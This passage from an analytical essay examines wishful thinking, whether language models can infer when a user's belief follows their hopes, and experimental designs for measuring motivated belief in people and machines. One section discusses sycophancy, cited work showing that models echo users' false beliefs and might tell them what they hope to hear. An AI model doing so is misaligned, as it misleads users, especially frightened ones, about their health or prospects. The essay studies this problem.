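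Even a perfect score would not show that a model can recognise wishful thinking. Suppose a father tells an assistant that his son's treatment is working. He gains nothing if the assistant believes him, so $R_S$ is the same whatever the assistant does and has no effect on what he says. The rational model implies that he will say whatever is most helpful, as long as he cares at all about the listener. It therefore gives the assistant no reason to discount his claim, even though his hope may have changed what he believes.

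Psychologists usually separate a source's competence from its motives, as *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) explains. The father may know all the facts and mean well, so checking his knowledge and benevolence could miss the problem. Among newer extensions of this work, *Under the Influence* (2026) studies vigilance in language models that carry out tasks on their own, and Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, test whether recent models can use motives such as greed and risk aversion to predict what players will do in two games.

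### Whether it can keep track of a user's mistake

An assistant has to recognize that a user believes something before it can ask why. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) found that language models have more trouble recognizing the user's own beliefs than other people's. The 15 models they tested correctly answered 80.7% of questions about other people's false beliefs, but only 54.4% of questions about false beliefs stated in the first person.

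The researchers later expanded the study to 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one when the user said "I believe that…". The models tended to correct the user's facts instead of acknowledging the belief. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs.

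The newer models could represent Mary's mistakes, so they probably had the concept of a false belief but treated a false statement by the user as something to correct. This still matters because an assistant has to understand the user's beliefs more often than anyone else's. A doctor treating a patient with delusions, for instance, needs a record of what the patient believes. But in these questions the user has already stated the belief, so the model does not have to infer it from what the user wants or from anything else.

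### Why false-belief tests do not answer the question

Most research on theory of mind in language models uses false-belief tests. In the classic version, one character puts an object somewhere, a second character moves it, and the model has to predict where the first character will look. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 12 such stories, which differ in whether the first character sees the move and in the order in which they mention the two places. People answer 83% of the false-belief questions correctly. *CogToM* (2026) also includes false beliefs about what a container holds, what an object is, and what other people believe. In each case, the right answer depends on what the character has seen or heard.

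Some stories mention a desire but don't test whether it affects what the character believes. In one item in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), a florist called Aiko wants to make a beautiful arrangement for a wedding. She sees a vase of fresh flowers, which wilt overnight without her noticing. The correct answer is that she believes they are fresh. Wishful thinking would lead her to the same belief, so a language model could answer correctly by assuming that people believe whatever suits them.

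If Aiko had noticed the wilted flowers, that crude assumption would give the wrong answer. A milder one would still give the right answer, because the exponential tilt has little effect when the evidence is clear. The tilt that makes Tom expect to get the job would still leave Aiko almost certain the flowers had wilted. False-belief tests use clear evidence so that each question has one right answer, which makes them poor at distinguishing objective from motivated belief.

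*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) makes the related criticism that existing tests assume a story contains all the relevant information and has a single correct answer, when there may be a range of possible beliefs. The paper acknowledges that it considers only beliefs, and that a full evaluation would also have to include desires and emotions.

It is also unclear how much a good score on these tests shows. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that language models respond to what a character knows, but less reliably than people do, and that small changes to a story can lead them to wrong answers. Models that reason before answering seem to handle such changes better, according to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). But their reasoning sometimes includes remarks like "this is a classic example of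 a false belief test", so they may be recognising a familiar puzzle.

### The missing comparison

A direct test would be to give a language model two versions of a story that differ only in what a character wants, and ask what the character believes in each. No published study appears to have done this, although the literature is large and one may exist.

The closest research examines whether motives affect a language model's own reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four studies of political opinion. In one of those studies, people read about an energy law after learning they would have to justify either their opinion or their party affiliation. Those who expected to justify their affiliation moved closer to their party's position.

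The language models did not reproduce these patterns. The researchers could calculate 22 correlations between a model's average answers and people's, and only three were statistically significant. The highest was 0.53. They could not calculate another 18 because the models gave too few usable answers. The study is recent but used small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku.

Results may differ when a model plays a particular person. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues assigned models eight personas and report that the models then reasoned towards conclusions that suited those identities. If so, the models have learned something about how people's opinions relate to their identities. But playing a partisan is a different task from judging what Tom believes about his interview. Identity is also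 a different motive from hope, and for similar reasons Augias and Barreto treat motivated reasoning as a broader category than wishful thinking.

### Dismissing a sound report, or trusting a hope

Without that comparison, nobody can say whether a given assistant tends towards over-attribution or under-attribution. Examples can still show what each would look like in a conversation.

Nadia tells a health assistant that her new blood pressure tablets are working. Suppose the tablets work for half of the patients who take them, and 90% of the patients they help say so. Among the patients they don't help, 20% would say the tablets were working if their beliefs were objective, and 60% would if their beliefs were wishful. After hearing Nadia, the assistant should put the chance that her tablets are working at 82% if her belief is objective and 60% if it is wishful.

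Suppose Nadia has measured her blood pressure every morning for a month but hasn't mentioned it. An assistant that attributes her confidence in the tablets to hope may tell her to ask for a different drug when she doesn't need one, which is over-attribution. If she has taken no measurements and only hopes the tablets are working, an assistant that treats her as objective may tell her she can skip her next check-up, which is under-attribution. An assistant could avoid both mistakes by asking whether she has any readings.

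It can be easy to misjudge what a person hopes is true. A man who claims disability benefit says he can't stand for more than ten minutes. He wants the money, so he has a motive to exaggerate, which is the kind of motive Wu and colleagues tested. But he presumably doesn't want to be disabled, so wishful thinking would lead him to overestimate how long he can stand. Software that discounted his claim because "he wants it to be true" would confuse a motive for lying with a motive for believing.

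Under-attribution can also lead an assistant to help someone act on a hope as if it were a fact. For example, Tom might say that he is about to start a new job and ask for help with a resignation letter, when his real chance of getting the job is 30%. An assistant that takes his statement as fact will write the letter.

An assistant can also mistake a choice based on optimism for a settled preference. Suppose another company offers Tom a job, he has to reply before he hears from the first, and he turns the offer down. Assume that having no job is worth 0 to him. If the assistant assumes he knows his real chance of getting the first job is 30%, it will infer that he values that job at least 3.3 times as highly as the second. If he thinks his chance is 54%, he need only value it about 1.9 times as highly. An assistant that remembers the first inference could spend months directing Tom towards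 jobs that he is unlikely to get and doesn't want that much.

Over-attribution would be just as unhelpful if Tom knew the odds and wanted to take the risk, because he would have to defend his decision every time he asked for help with it.

### Telling people what they hope to hear

An assistant that understood a user's hopes perfectly could still misuse that knowledge. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to please its user at the expense of the truth. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models express views that match a user's false beliefs. They connect this to training that rewards following instructions and satisfying users, and suggest that models might do it less if they took more account of the user's beliefs and motives.

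This is compatible with the finding by Suzgun and colleagues that models correct their users too readily. A model that does not separate what the user believes from what is true can make both mistakes. It may overlook the user's belief because the belief is false, or adopt the belief as its own.

Agreeing with a user's beliefs differs from catering to their wishes. A woman who finds a lump may believe it is cancer and hope it isn't. An assistant that echoed her belief would agree that it sounds serious, while one that catered to her hopes would tell her it was nothing to worry about. Evidence that models echo users' beliefs therefore doesn't show that they tell users what they hope to hear. Training on user satisfaction could plausibly encourage both, since people may give higher ratings to answers they enjoy.

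If an assistant did this, it would probably influence wishful people most, because they need less evidence to accept good news. Augias and Barreto cite a 2019 experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, which found that people think wishfully to reduce their anxiety about bad events. Frightened users may therefore be the easiest to reassure falsely.

Suppose Tom asks an assistant about his chances of getting a job, and it encourages him as it would anyone else. Its encouragement is not evidence of his chances, but Tom thinks he would be twice as likely to get such an answer if he had the job as if he didn't. His estimate rises from 54% to 70%. If he asks again the next day and treats the answer as fresh evidence, it rises to 82%, though his real chance is still 30%.

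An assistant that tried to avoid this by distrusting good news would make a different mistake. If the evidence shows that the woman's lump is probably harmless, the assistant should tell her so, even though she hopes to hear it. The definition of objective belief gives a better standard, which is that the same evidence should lead the assistant to give her the same probability, whichever answer she wants. Her fear is still a good reason for the assistant to choose its words with care.

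## How to test whether a belief follows a desire

An assistant has an objective belief about a frightened woman's health if it gives her the same probability whichever answer she hopes for. Experimenters can apply the same standard to people by showing two groups the same evidence, giving them reasons to want opposite answers, and comparing what they believe.

### Stakes, evidence and rewards

The experimenter has to assign the stakes at random, because people who choose their own stakes tend to bet on what they already expect. Even in the racetrack study, which compared people just before and just after they bet, the bettors may have become more confident out of pride rather than hope of winning money. As Mayraz points out, a horse's performance reflects on the judgement of whoever backed it. Pride is also a motive, but it would not affect beliefs about a stake that was assigned at random.

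Both groups must also take in the same evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein assigned people to negotiate as plaintiff or defendant. Mayraz suggests that they may have focused on the arguments for their own side while preparing, and then remembered those best. The two sides' predictions could then differ even if each person judged fairly what they remembered.

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) raise a similar doubt in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* about the experiment by Mijović-Prelec and Prelec. Participants predicted a pattern before seeing it and then had to identify it. Their answers leaned towards their predictions, which could be confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already thinks. Their answers also leaned this way in a control condition that gave them little reason for wishful thinking.

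Finally, the experimenter should pay people for accuracy. Otherwise they lose nothing by naming the outcome they would enjoy, as a fan does when he cheers. But when someone already has a stake in the outcome, paying for accuracy gives her a reason to misreport her belief, which is called hedging.

Suppose a farmer will earn £9 if the price of wheat is high and £4 if it is low, and an experimenter offers her £1 for correctly guessing which it will be. She thinks the two are equally likely. If she dislikes risk, she should guess "low", because the extra pound is worth more to her when she has earned only £4. If she values money by its logarithm, a common way to represent aversion to risk, she should keep guessing "low" until she thinks the chance of a high price is above 68%. She would look like a pessimist even if she were quite wishful. Hedging therefore tends to hide wishful thinking, though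 someone who enjoyed risk would guess "high" and appear wishful when she wasn't.

Asking for a probability does not solve the problem. In one popular method, the participant states how likely her answer is to be right, and a computer draws a random probability. If her number is at least as high as the computer's, she wins a prize if her answer is right. Otherwise, she wins the prize with the probability the computer drew. She does best by telling the truth, however she feels about risk, as long as the prize is worth the same to her whether or not she is right. But this condition fails if her answer is red, red means that she loses money, and the prize is worth twice as much to her after a loss. If she thinks red has an even chance, she then does best by saying 67%.

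### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz designed his own experiment to meet these requirements and reported it in *Wishful Thinking* (2011). He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict the price on a later day. The price could range from £4,000 to £16,000. In half of the sessions the students played farmers, who would sell wheat at that price, and in the other half they played bakers, who would have to buy it. Each student received £1 for every £1,000 of imaginary profit (50p in a few sessions), plus a bonus that depended on the accuracy of the prediction.

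On average, farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, with a standard error of £123. Both groups saw the same charts and had not chosen their roles, so neither private information nor pride explains the difference. This excludes 13 students who admitted sometimes reporting something other than their best guess. Including them reduces the difference to £390, as one would expect if they were hedging.

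The experiment also tested two of the formal models against each other. Suppose the evidence gives a normal distribution for the price $x$, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a farmer earns κ for each extra pound on the price. The exponential tilt multiplies this distribution by $e^{\omega\kappa x}$, and

$$e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}\; e^{\omega\kappa x} \;\propto\; e^{-(x-\mu-\omega\kappa\sigma^2)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

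The farmer's belief keeps its shape, but its mean moves up by $\omega\kappa\sigma^2$, while a baker's moves down by the same amount. The size of the accuracy bonus does not appear in the formula, so it should make no difference. Mayraz shows that in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, where people balance pleasant expectations against the harm from mistakes, the shift should be inversely proportional to the bonus. A bonus five times as large should therefore cut the shift to a fifth.

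The gap between farmers and bakers did not shrink when the largest possible bonus was higher. It was £298 when that bonus was £1 and £645 when it was £5. The increase could easily be due to chance, but a fall to a fifth is hard to reconcile with the data (p = 0.014). Both models also predict more bias when people are less certain, and the results fit this prediction. The gap was £635 for the six charts that students found hardest to predict and £269 for the other six. Mayraz also halved the money at stake in two sessions. The gap was about half as large, but there were too few students to tell whether this was due to chance.

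If students had thought the task was hopeless and simply named a price they liked, the gap should have been largest among the least confident students. It was larger among confident students, at £628 compared with £276 among the others, though the evidence for that difference is weak.

### An elusive effect

Other experimenters have often looked for wishful thinking and failed to find it. Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, showed people a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads in two colours, and asked how likely a random draw was to produce a particular colour. In four experiments, people's estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them some.

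Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) looked for wishful thinking again in football, where it is notoriously common. In *Predicting World Cup Results*, they promised people money if a randomly chosen team won its next match. Those people thought the team more likely to win than did people who would be paid if its opponents won. Wishful thinking could explain the difference, but so could the attention that the promise draws to a team, which may seem stronger merely because someone has singled it out. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs another group, for whom a team is singled out but no money depends on the result.

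The most reliable older evidence that beliefs follow desires comes from card games in which people predict a marked card more often when it would win them money. But when half the cards are marked, either guess is equally likely to be right, so a player may guess the card she wants without believing it will come. Krizan and Windschitl's 2007 review of such studies supports this suspicion because, according to Engelmann and colleagues, it found wishful thinking in people's predictions but not in their stated confidence or probability estimates.

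Economists have had mixed results too. Engelmann and colleagues report that Coutts found the effect in only one of three tasks, and that Barron found no sign that people gave more weight to good news than to bad when judging their chances of winning money. In 2022, Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez tried to replicate Mayraz's result and found apparent pessimism instead.

### Shocks and losses

Engelmann and colleagues noticed that nearly all of these laboratory studies used prizes, while most of the suggestive evidence from everyday life concerns things people dread, such as illness. They therefore ran experiments in which people had something to fear.

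In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch on a screen for 0.15 seconds and said whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial, they learned which direction was dangerous. If the patch tilted that way, they had a one in three chance of getting an unpleasant electric shock within the next eight seconds, whatever they answered. The dangerous direction changed during the experiment, so a habit of answering "left" could not affect the result. The experimenters measured wishful thinking by how much more accurate people were when the patch tilted in the safe direction than when it tilted in the dangerous one.

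Later experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and changed the task. In one, people saw a series of eight patches and judged which way they mostly leaned. In another, they had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. A 2022 draft of the paper gives detailed results for the first four experiments:

| Task and threat | Participants | Accuracy when safe minus accuracy when dangerous |
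|---|---|---|
| One patch, electric shock | 60 | 4 percentage points |
| One patch, loss of 10p or £5 | 221 | 17 |
| Eight patches, loss of £1 | 426 | 4 |
| 100 dots, loss of £1 | 409 | 8.5 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Hedging cannot explain them, because someone who wanted the accuracy bonus to make up for a loss would have reported the dangerous pattern more often.

Clumsiness caused by fear cannot explain why people in the experiment with one patch and a loss of money were more accurate on safe patches than when there was no threat. Accuracy was 77% when the patch was safe, 71% when there was no threat and 60% when the patch was dangerous. People also do not seem to have been trying to avoid the loss by giving the right answer. In a questionnaire, 77% of participants in the three experiments with money correctly said that their answers had no effect on losses,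 and they showed as much wishful thinking as the rest.

The published paper adds a fifth experiment, with 600 people, that described the money as either a loss or a gain. People were again wishful about losses but slightly pessimistic about gains. This may explain why so many experiments with prizes found no wishful thinking. It also suggests that a single value of ω cannot describe how a person thinks about both good and bad outcomes.

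### What makes people more or less wishful

Engelmann and colleagues had started from a model in which people reduce their anxiety by distorting what they saw, at some cost. It predicts that the gap in belief between safe and dangerous patterns will be

$$W = \frac{2\,a\,q\,Z}{M + 2\lambda}$$

Here $a$ is how prone the person is to anxiety, $q$ is the chance that a dangerous pattern leads to harm, and $Z$ is how bad the harm is. $M$ is the accuracy bonus and λ is the difficulty of self-deception, which is greater when the pattern is clear. The gap should therefore grow with the threat and shrink as the bonus increases or the pattern becomes clearer.

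Only the last prediction clearly held. In the experiment with shocks, the gap was about 8 points for the hardest patches and 2.4 for the easiest. Raising the bonus from 5p to £10 did not reduce wishful thinking overall, although people said they concentrated more and took longer to answer. Raising the loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious, but increased the gap by only 2.7 points, which could be chance.

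The bonus did help some people in the dot task, where effort could make the evidence clearer. About 38% of participants said they sometimes counted the dots. When the bonus was high, these participants took longer, were more accurate, and showed less wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that a reward reduces wishful thinking only if it leads people to get better evidence. In a revised model, self-deception carries no penalty up to a limit set by how clear the evidence is, and is impossible beyond it.

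This suggests that having a lot to lose doesn't by itself make experts objective. Higher stakes may make a surgeon less wishful if she can order another scan, because she will order it, but they may not if she has to judge from a blurred image.

The results also make it difficult to state the size of the effect as a coupling strength. Averaged over all participants in the first four experiments, accuracy was 78.0% for safe patterns and 69.7% for dangerous ones. If we treat accuracy as a rough measure of belief, the threat moved people's log-odds by about 0.22 in the direction they preferred, enough to turn an even chance into 55%. (In the first experiment, the effect on people's stated confidence was about as large as the effect on their accuracy.)

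For a single patch and a loss of money, the shift was about 0.4. A one in three chance of losing £5 is an average loss of £1.67, so ω would be about 0.24 per pound. If the shift was the same for a loss of 10p, ω would be about 12 per pound. For Mayraz's students, the formula above gives 0.06 per pound if a typical student's uncertainty about the price had a standard deviation of £2,000. These values are too far apart to be measurements of one constant.

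When people judged what Josh believed in the marble game, they attributed about the same bias to him whether he stood to win $1 or $5. On this evidence, ignoring the amount may be closer to how wishful thinking works, though it had seemed to be a flaw in their theory of mind. Their mistake may instead have been to expect wishful thinking in a game where the players had something to win.

Engelmann and colleagues measured each person's wishful thinking twice, using different halves of the trials, and the two measurements correlated at about 0.5. Some people showed the opposite bias and expected the worst. An observer who has watched someone on many occasions can therefore learn something about how wishful that person is, instead of relying on an average across people.

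### People who started with different views

Many studies of motivated reasoning compare people who already care about an issue, such as supporters and opponents of a policy. A general objection is that people who want different things often started with different beliefs, and people with different priors can react differently to the same evidence even if their desires have no effect. Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman note that Hahn and Harris (2014) offered alternative explanations for some of the evidence on wishful thinking.

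Suppose a council publishes a report finding that a new tram line would reduce traffic. A supporter of the tram already thought this 80% likely, and an opponent thought it 20% likely. Both think there is a 50% chance that the report is careful. A careful report would be right 90% of the time, and a careless one half the time.

The supporter expected a careful report to favour the tram with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the opponent with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Both expected a careless report to favour it half the time. After reading that the report favours the tram, the supporter thinks it is 60% likely to be careful, and the opponent thinks it is 34% likely. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and their wishes played no part, although each seems to be judging the report by whether they like its answer.

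The same objection applies to studies in which people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Engelmann and colleagues cite critics who argue that ordinary Bayesian updating can produce this pattern.

Asking people for their priors and adjusting for them would only partly help. Two people who both think the tram is 80% likely to reduce traffic may still disagree about how far to trust the council, and an experimenter would have to measure every such opinion. Assigning stakes at random avoids this problem because the groups' prior views can then differ on average only by chance, even though individual farmers and bakers in Mayraz's experiment surely had different ideas about wheat prices. Engelmann and colleagues went further by giving each person both kinds of stake, so that a participant's views on one occasion could be compared with their views on another.

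The dot task is slightly weaker than the others in this respect because people could decide when to stop looking. Someone who stopped as soon as the safe colour seemed to be ahead would have less evidence in those trials. Choosing how much evidence to collect is not motivated belief in the sense used here. A patch that disappears after 0.15 seconds removes that choice.

Random assignment also limits which desires an experiment can study. Researchers can't assign a parent the hope that a child will recover, or a person a lifelong loyalty to a political party. Experiments that meet the objection about priors have had to use small, temporary desires, so we may learn little from them about the strongest ones.

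### A test based on choices

A machine often observes only people's actions. Suppose it can watch Ana decide whether to accept gambles that pay $V$ if they succeed and cost her 1 if they fail. The test is to find the lowest chance of success, $p$, at which she will accept.

If her belief is objective and she cares only about the average payoff, she is indifferent when $pV = 1 - p$, which gives $p = 1/(1+V)$. That is 50% when she can win 1 and 33% when she can win 2. If she tilts her belief according to what the gamble would pay, she is indifferent when

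$$p\,e^{\omega V}\,V = (1-p)\,e^{-\omega} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{e^{-\omega(V+1)}}{V}$$

With ω at 0.5, these thresholds fall to 27% and 10%.

A general optimist could also accept the first gamble at 27%. She multiplies the odds of success by the same number, here 2.72, whatever she stands to gain. To tell her apart from a wishful thinker, the observer has to change the stakes:

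| Possible win | Possible loss | Objective | General optimist | Wishful, ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 16% | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 42% | 31% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 60% | 25% |

The bottom two rows show the most distinctive prediction. When the possible loss doubles from 2 to 4, the objective person and the optimist both demand a better chance, but the wishful person accepts a worse one because she has a stronger motive to believe she won't lose. If loss size matters as little as Engelmann and colleagues found, real people will not behave like the wishful person.

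The details depend on the version of the theory. Augias and Barreto assume that people take the downside of deceiving themselves into account when they choose, which would put the first two thresholds at 38% and 19%. On Mayraz's account, a person with no stake in an event judges a gamble on it objectively when someone first offers it, and becomes wishful only once she holds it. He would expect Ana to demand a 50% chance before accepting the first gamble, but to keep it at 27% if someone had already given it to her, though people may also keep things for other reasons.

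The larger difficulty is that Ana's utility may not be proportional to the money. An objective person would accept the first two gambles at 27% and 10% if winning 1 meant 2.7 times as much to her as losing 1, and winning 2 meant nine times as much. As the example of the bridge showed, an objective gambler could make any such choice that a wishful thinker makes. The observer can narrow the possibilities by offering the same payoffs on the roll of a die. If Ana demands a 50% chance on the die but only 27% on a football match, how she values money can't explain the difference. But she might enjoy football, or prefer gambles whose odds nobody knows.

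So the observer still needs to ask Ana what she believes. At the point where she is willing to accept the first gamble, the wishful Ana says it has a 50% chance of success, and the objective gambler says 27%.

Asking people for their beliefs also allows a check that doesn't require measuring utility. Suppose the evidence gives a team a 40% chance of winning. One random group gains 1 if the team wins and loses 1 if it doesn't, and another group gets the reverse. Each group estimates the probability of the outcome that pays it. Objective people will say 40% for a win and 60% for no win, and general optimists about the team will say 64% and 36%. Both pairs add up to 100%. Wishful people with ω at 0.5 will say 64% and 80%, for a total of about 145%. Hedging by people who dislike risk lowers the total, so a total clearly above 100% is still evidence of wishful thinking.

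### A proposed set of tests for machines

The four proposed tests below adapt these designs to machines. They are not an established benchmark, and their usefulness has yet to be tested. Each works with a language model, which can answer questions about a story, and with an explicit model, whose inferred belief a programmer can read directly.

It makes sense to test a method first on simulated agents, because the experimenter can set ω, the strength of the coupling between desire and belief. One method wrongly attributed wishful thinking to the traveller on the grid when ω was zero. A method that makes this error isn't ready to be used on people.

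The first test gives two people opposite stakes in the same price. The machine reads about two students who draw lots to be a farmer or a baker, study the same chart of wheat prices, and privately predict the price for a small reward. It then has to state what price each student expects. The roles are assigned by lot because a machine might reasonably assume that a real farmer knows more about wheat. A machine with a rational theory of mind will give the same answer for both students. If its theory of mind is optimistic, it will give a higher price for the farmer than for the baker, and the gap will be widest when the chart is hard to read.

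Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. One is to add a third student who has no money at stake but whom the story singles out in the same way, to check whether the machine is reacting to the emphasis. The other is to ask the machine for its own forecast. If its forecast also rises when the story is about a farmer, the machine is wrongly treating the farmer's wish as evidence about wheat. For a language model, the experimenter should repeat the test with many different wordings and subjects, and should describe the stakes sometimes as gains and sometimes as losses.

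The second test compares informants. A team's fan, a neutral observer and a fan of the rival team have all seen the same ten matches, and each privately predicts that the team will win. A machine with a rational theory of mind will revise its own estimate by the same amount whichever prediction it hears. A machine with an optimistic theory of mind will revise its estimate most for the rival fan's prediction and least for the team's own fan's.

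The experimenter can add a tipster who supports neither team but earns a commission on every bet. If the machine discounts the tipster's public advice but accepts the fan's private prediction, it is adjusting only for possible lies. If it also discounts the fan's prediction, it is adjusting for the effect of the fan's hopes on the fan's beliefs as well.

In the third test, the machine watches someone make choices and then predicts what they will do when the situation changes. It might see Ana accept gambles that win 1 or lose 1, hear how likely she thinks they are to succeed, and predict her threshold for accepting a gamble when she could lose 4. The three theories in the table give thresholds of 80%, 60% and 25%. The experimenter scores the machine against choices it has not seen.

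A change in the world can also distinguish the theories. An objective Ana and a wishful Ana who both follow the softmax rule may have been taking the shortcut equally often, but they would respond differently if the bridge started to open on more mornings.

The experimenter can also change the desire. Suppose a farmer in the first test sells his wheat in advance at a fixed price and gets no new information. Under a rational theory of mind, his forecast should stay the same. Under the exponential tilt, it should fall to the neutral forecast. If his desire had only shaped his prior, as in the simplest model of Tom and his job, the forecast would be too high but would not fall. Few researchers seem to have tried this with people, so the test could teach us as much about people as about machines.

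In the last test, people do one of these tasks themselves, with random stakes, while the machine predicts their answers. The experimenter compares how far the stakes shifted people's log-odds with the shift the machine predicted. The machine over-attributes motivated belief if it predicts a larger shift than people show, and under-attributes it if it predicts a smaller one. The people must be players, not observers, for the reason shown by the marble game.

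| Test | Rational theory of mind | Optimistic theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the stakes | Same belief for farmer and baker | Higher price expected by the farmer |
| Compare informants | Fan, neutral and rival equally persuasive | Rival most persuasive, fan least |
| Raise the possible loss from 2 to 4 | Threshold rises from 67% to 80% | Threshold falls from 31% to 25% |
| Remove the stake | Forecast unchanged | Forecast returns to neutral |
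| Compare with people | No shift expected, so too little wherever people are wishful | Shift expected, so too much wherever people are objective |

The figures in the third row are based on the assumptions that Ana cares only about the average payoff and that the optimistic machine uses an exponential tilt with ω = 0.5.

Because ω varied so much between experiments, it would be better to compare the shifts separately for each task and stake size than to reduce them to one number. In the experiment with one patch and a loss of money, people shifted by about 0.4 in log-odds. A machine that predicted no shift would underestimate it by that amount. If its designers built in a shift of 0.4 everywhere to correct this, the machine would overestimate the shift when people stood to gain.

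Measuring people accurately enough will take a large sample. If answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an experimenter needs about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. Testing each person many times, as Engelmann and colleagues did, reduces the number of people needed. Asking a language model the same question 250 times is no substitute for a large sample, because it measures how much one model's answers vary, not how well they generalize to other stories.
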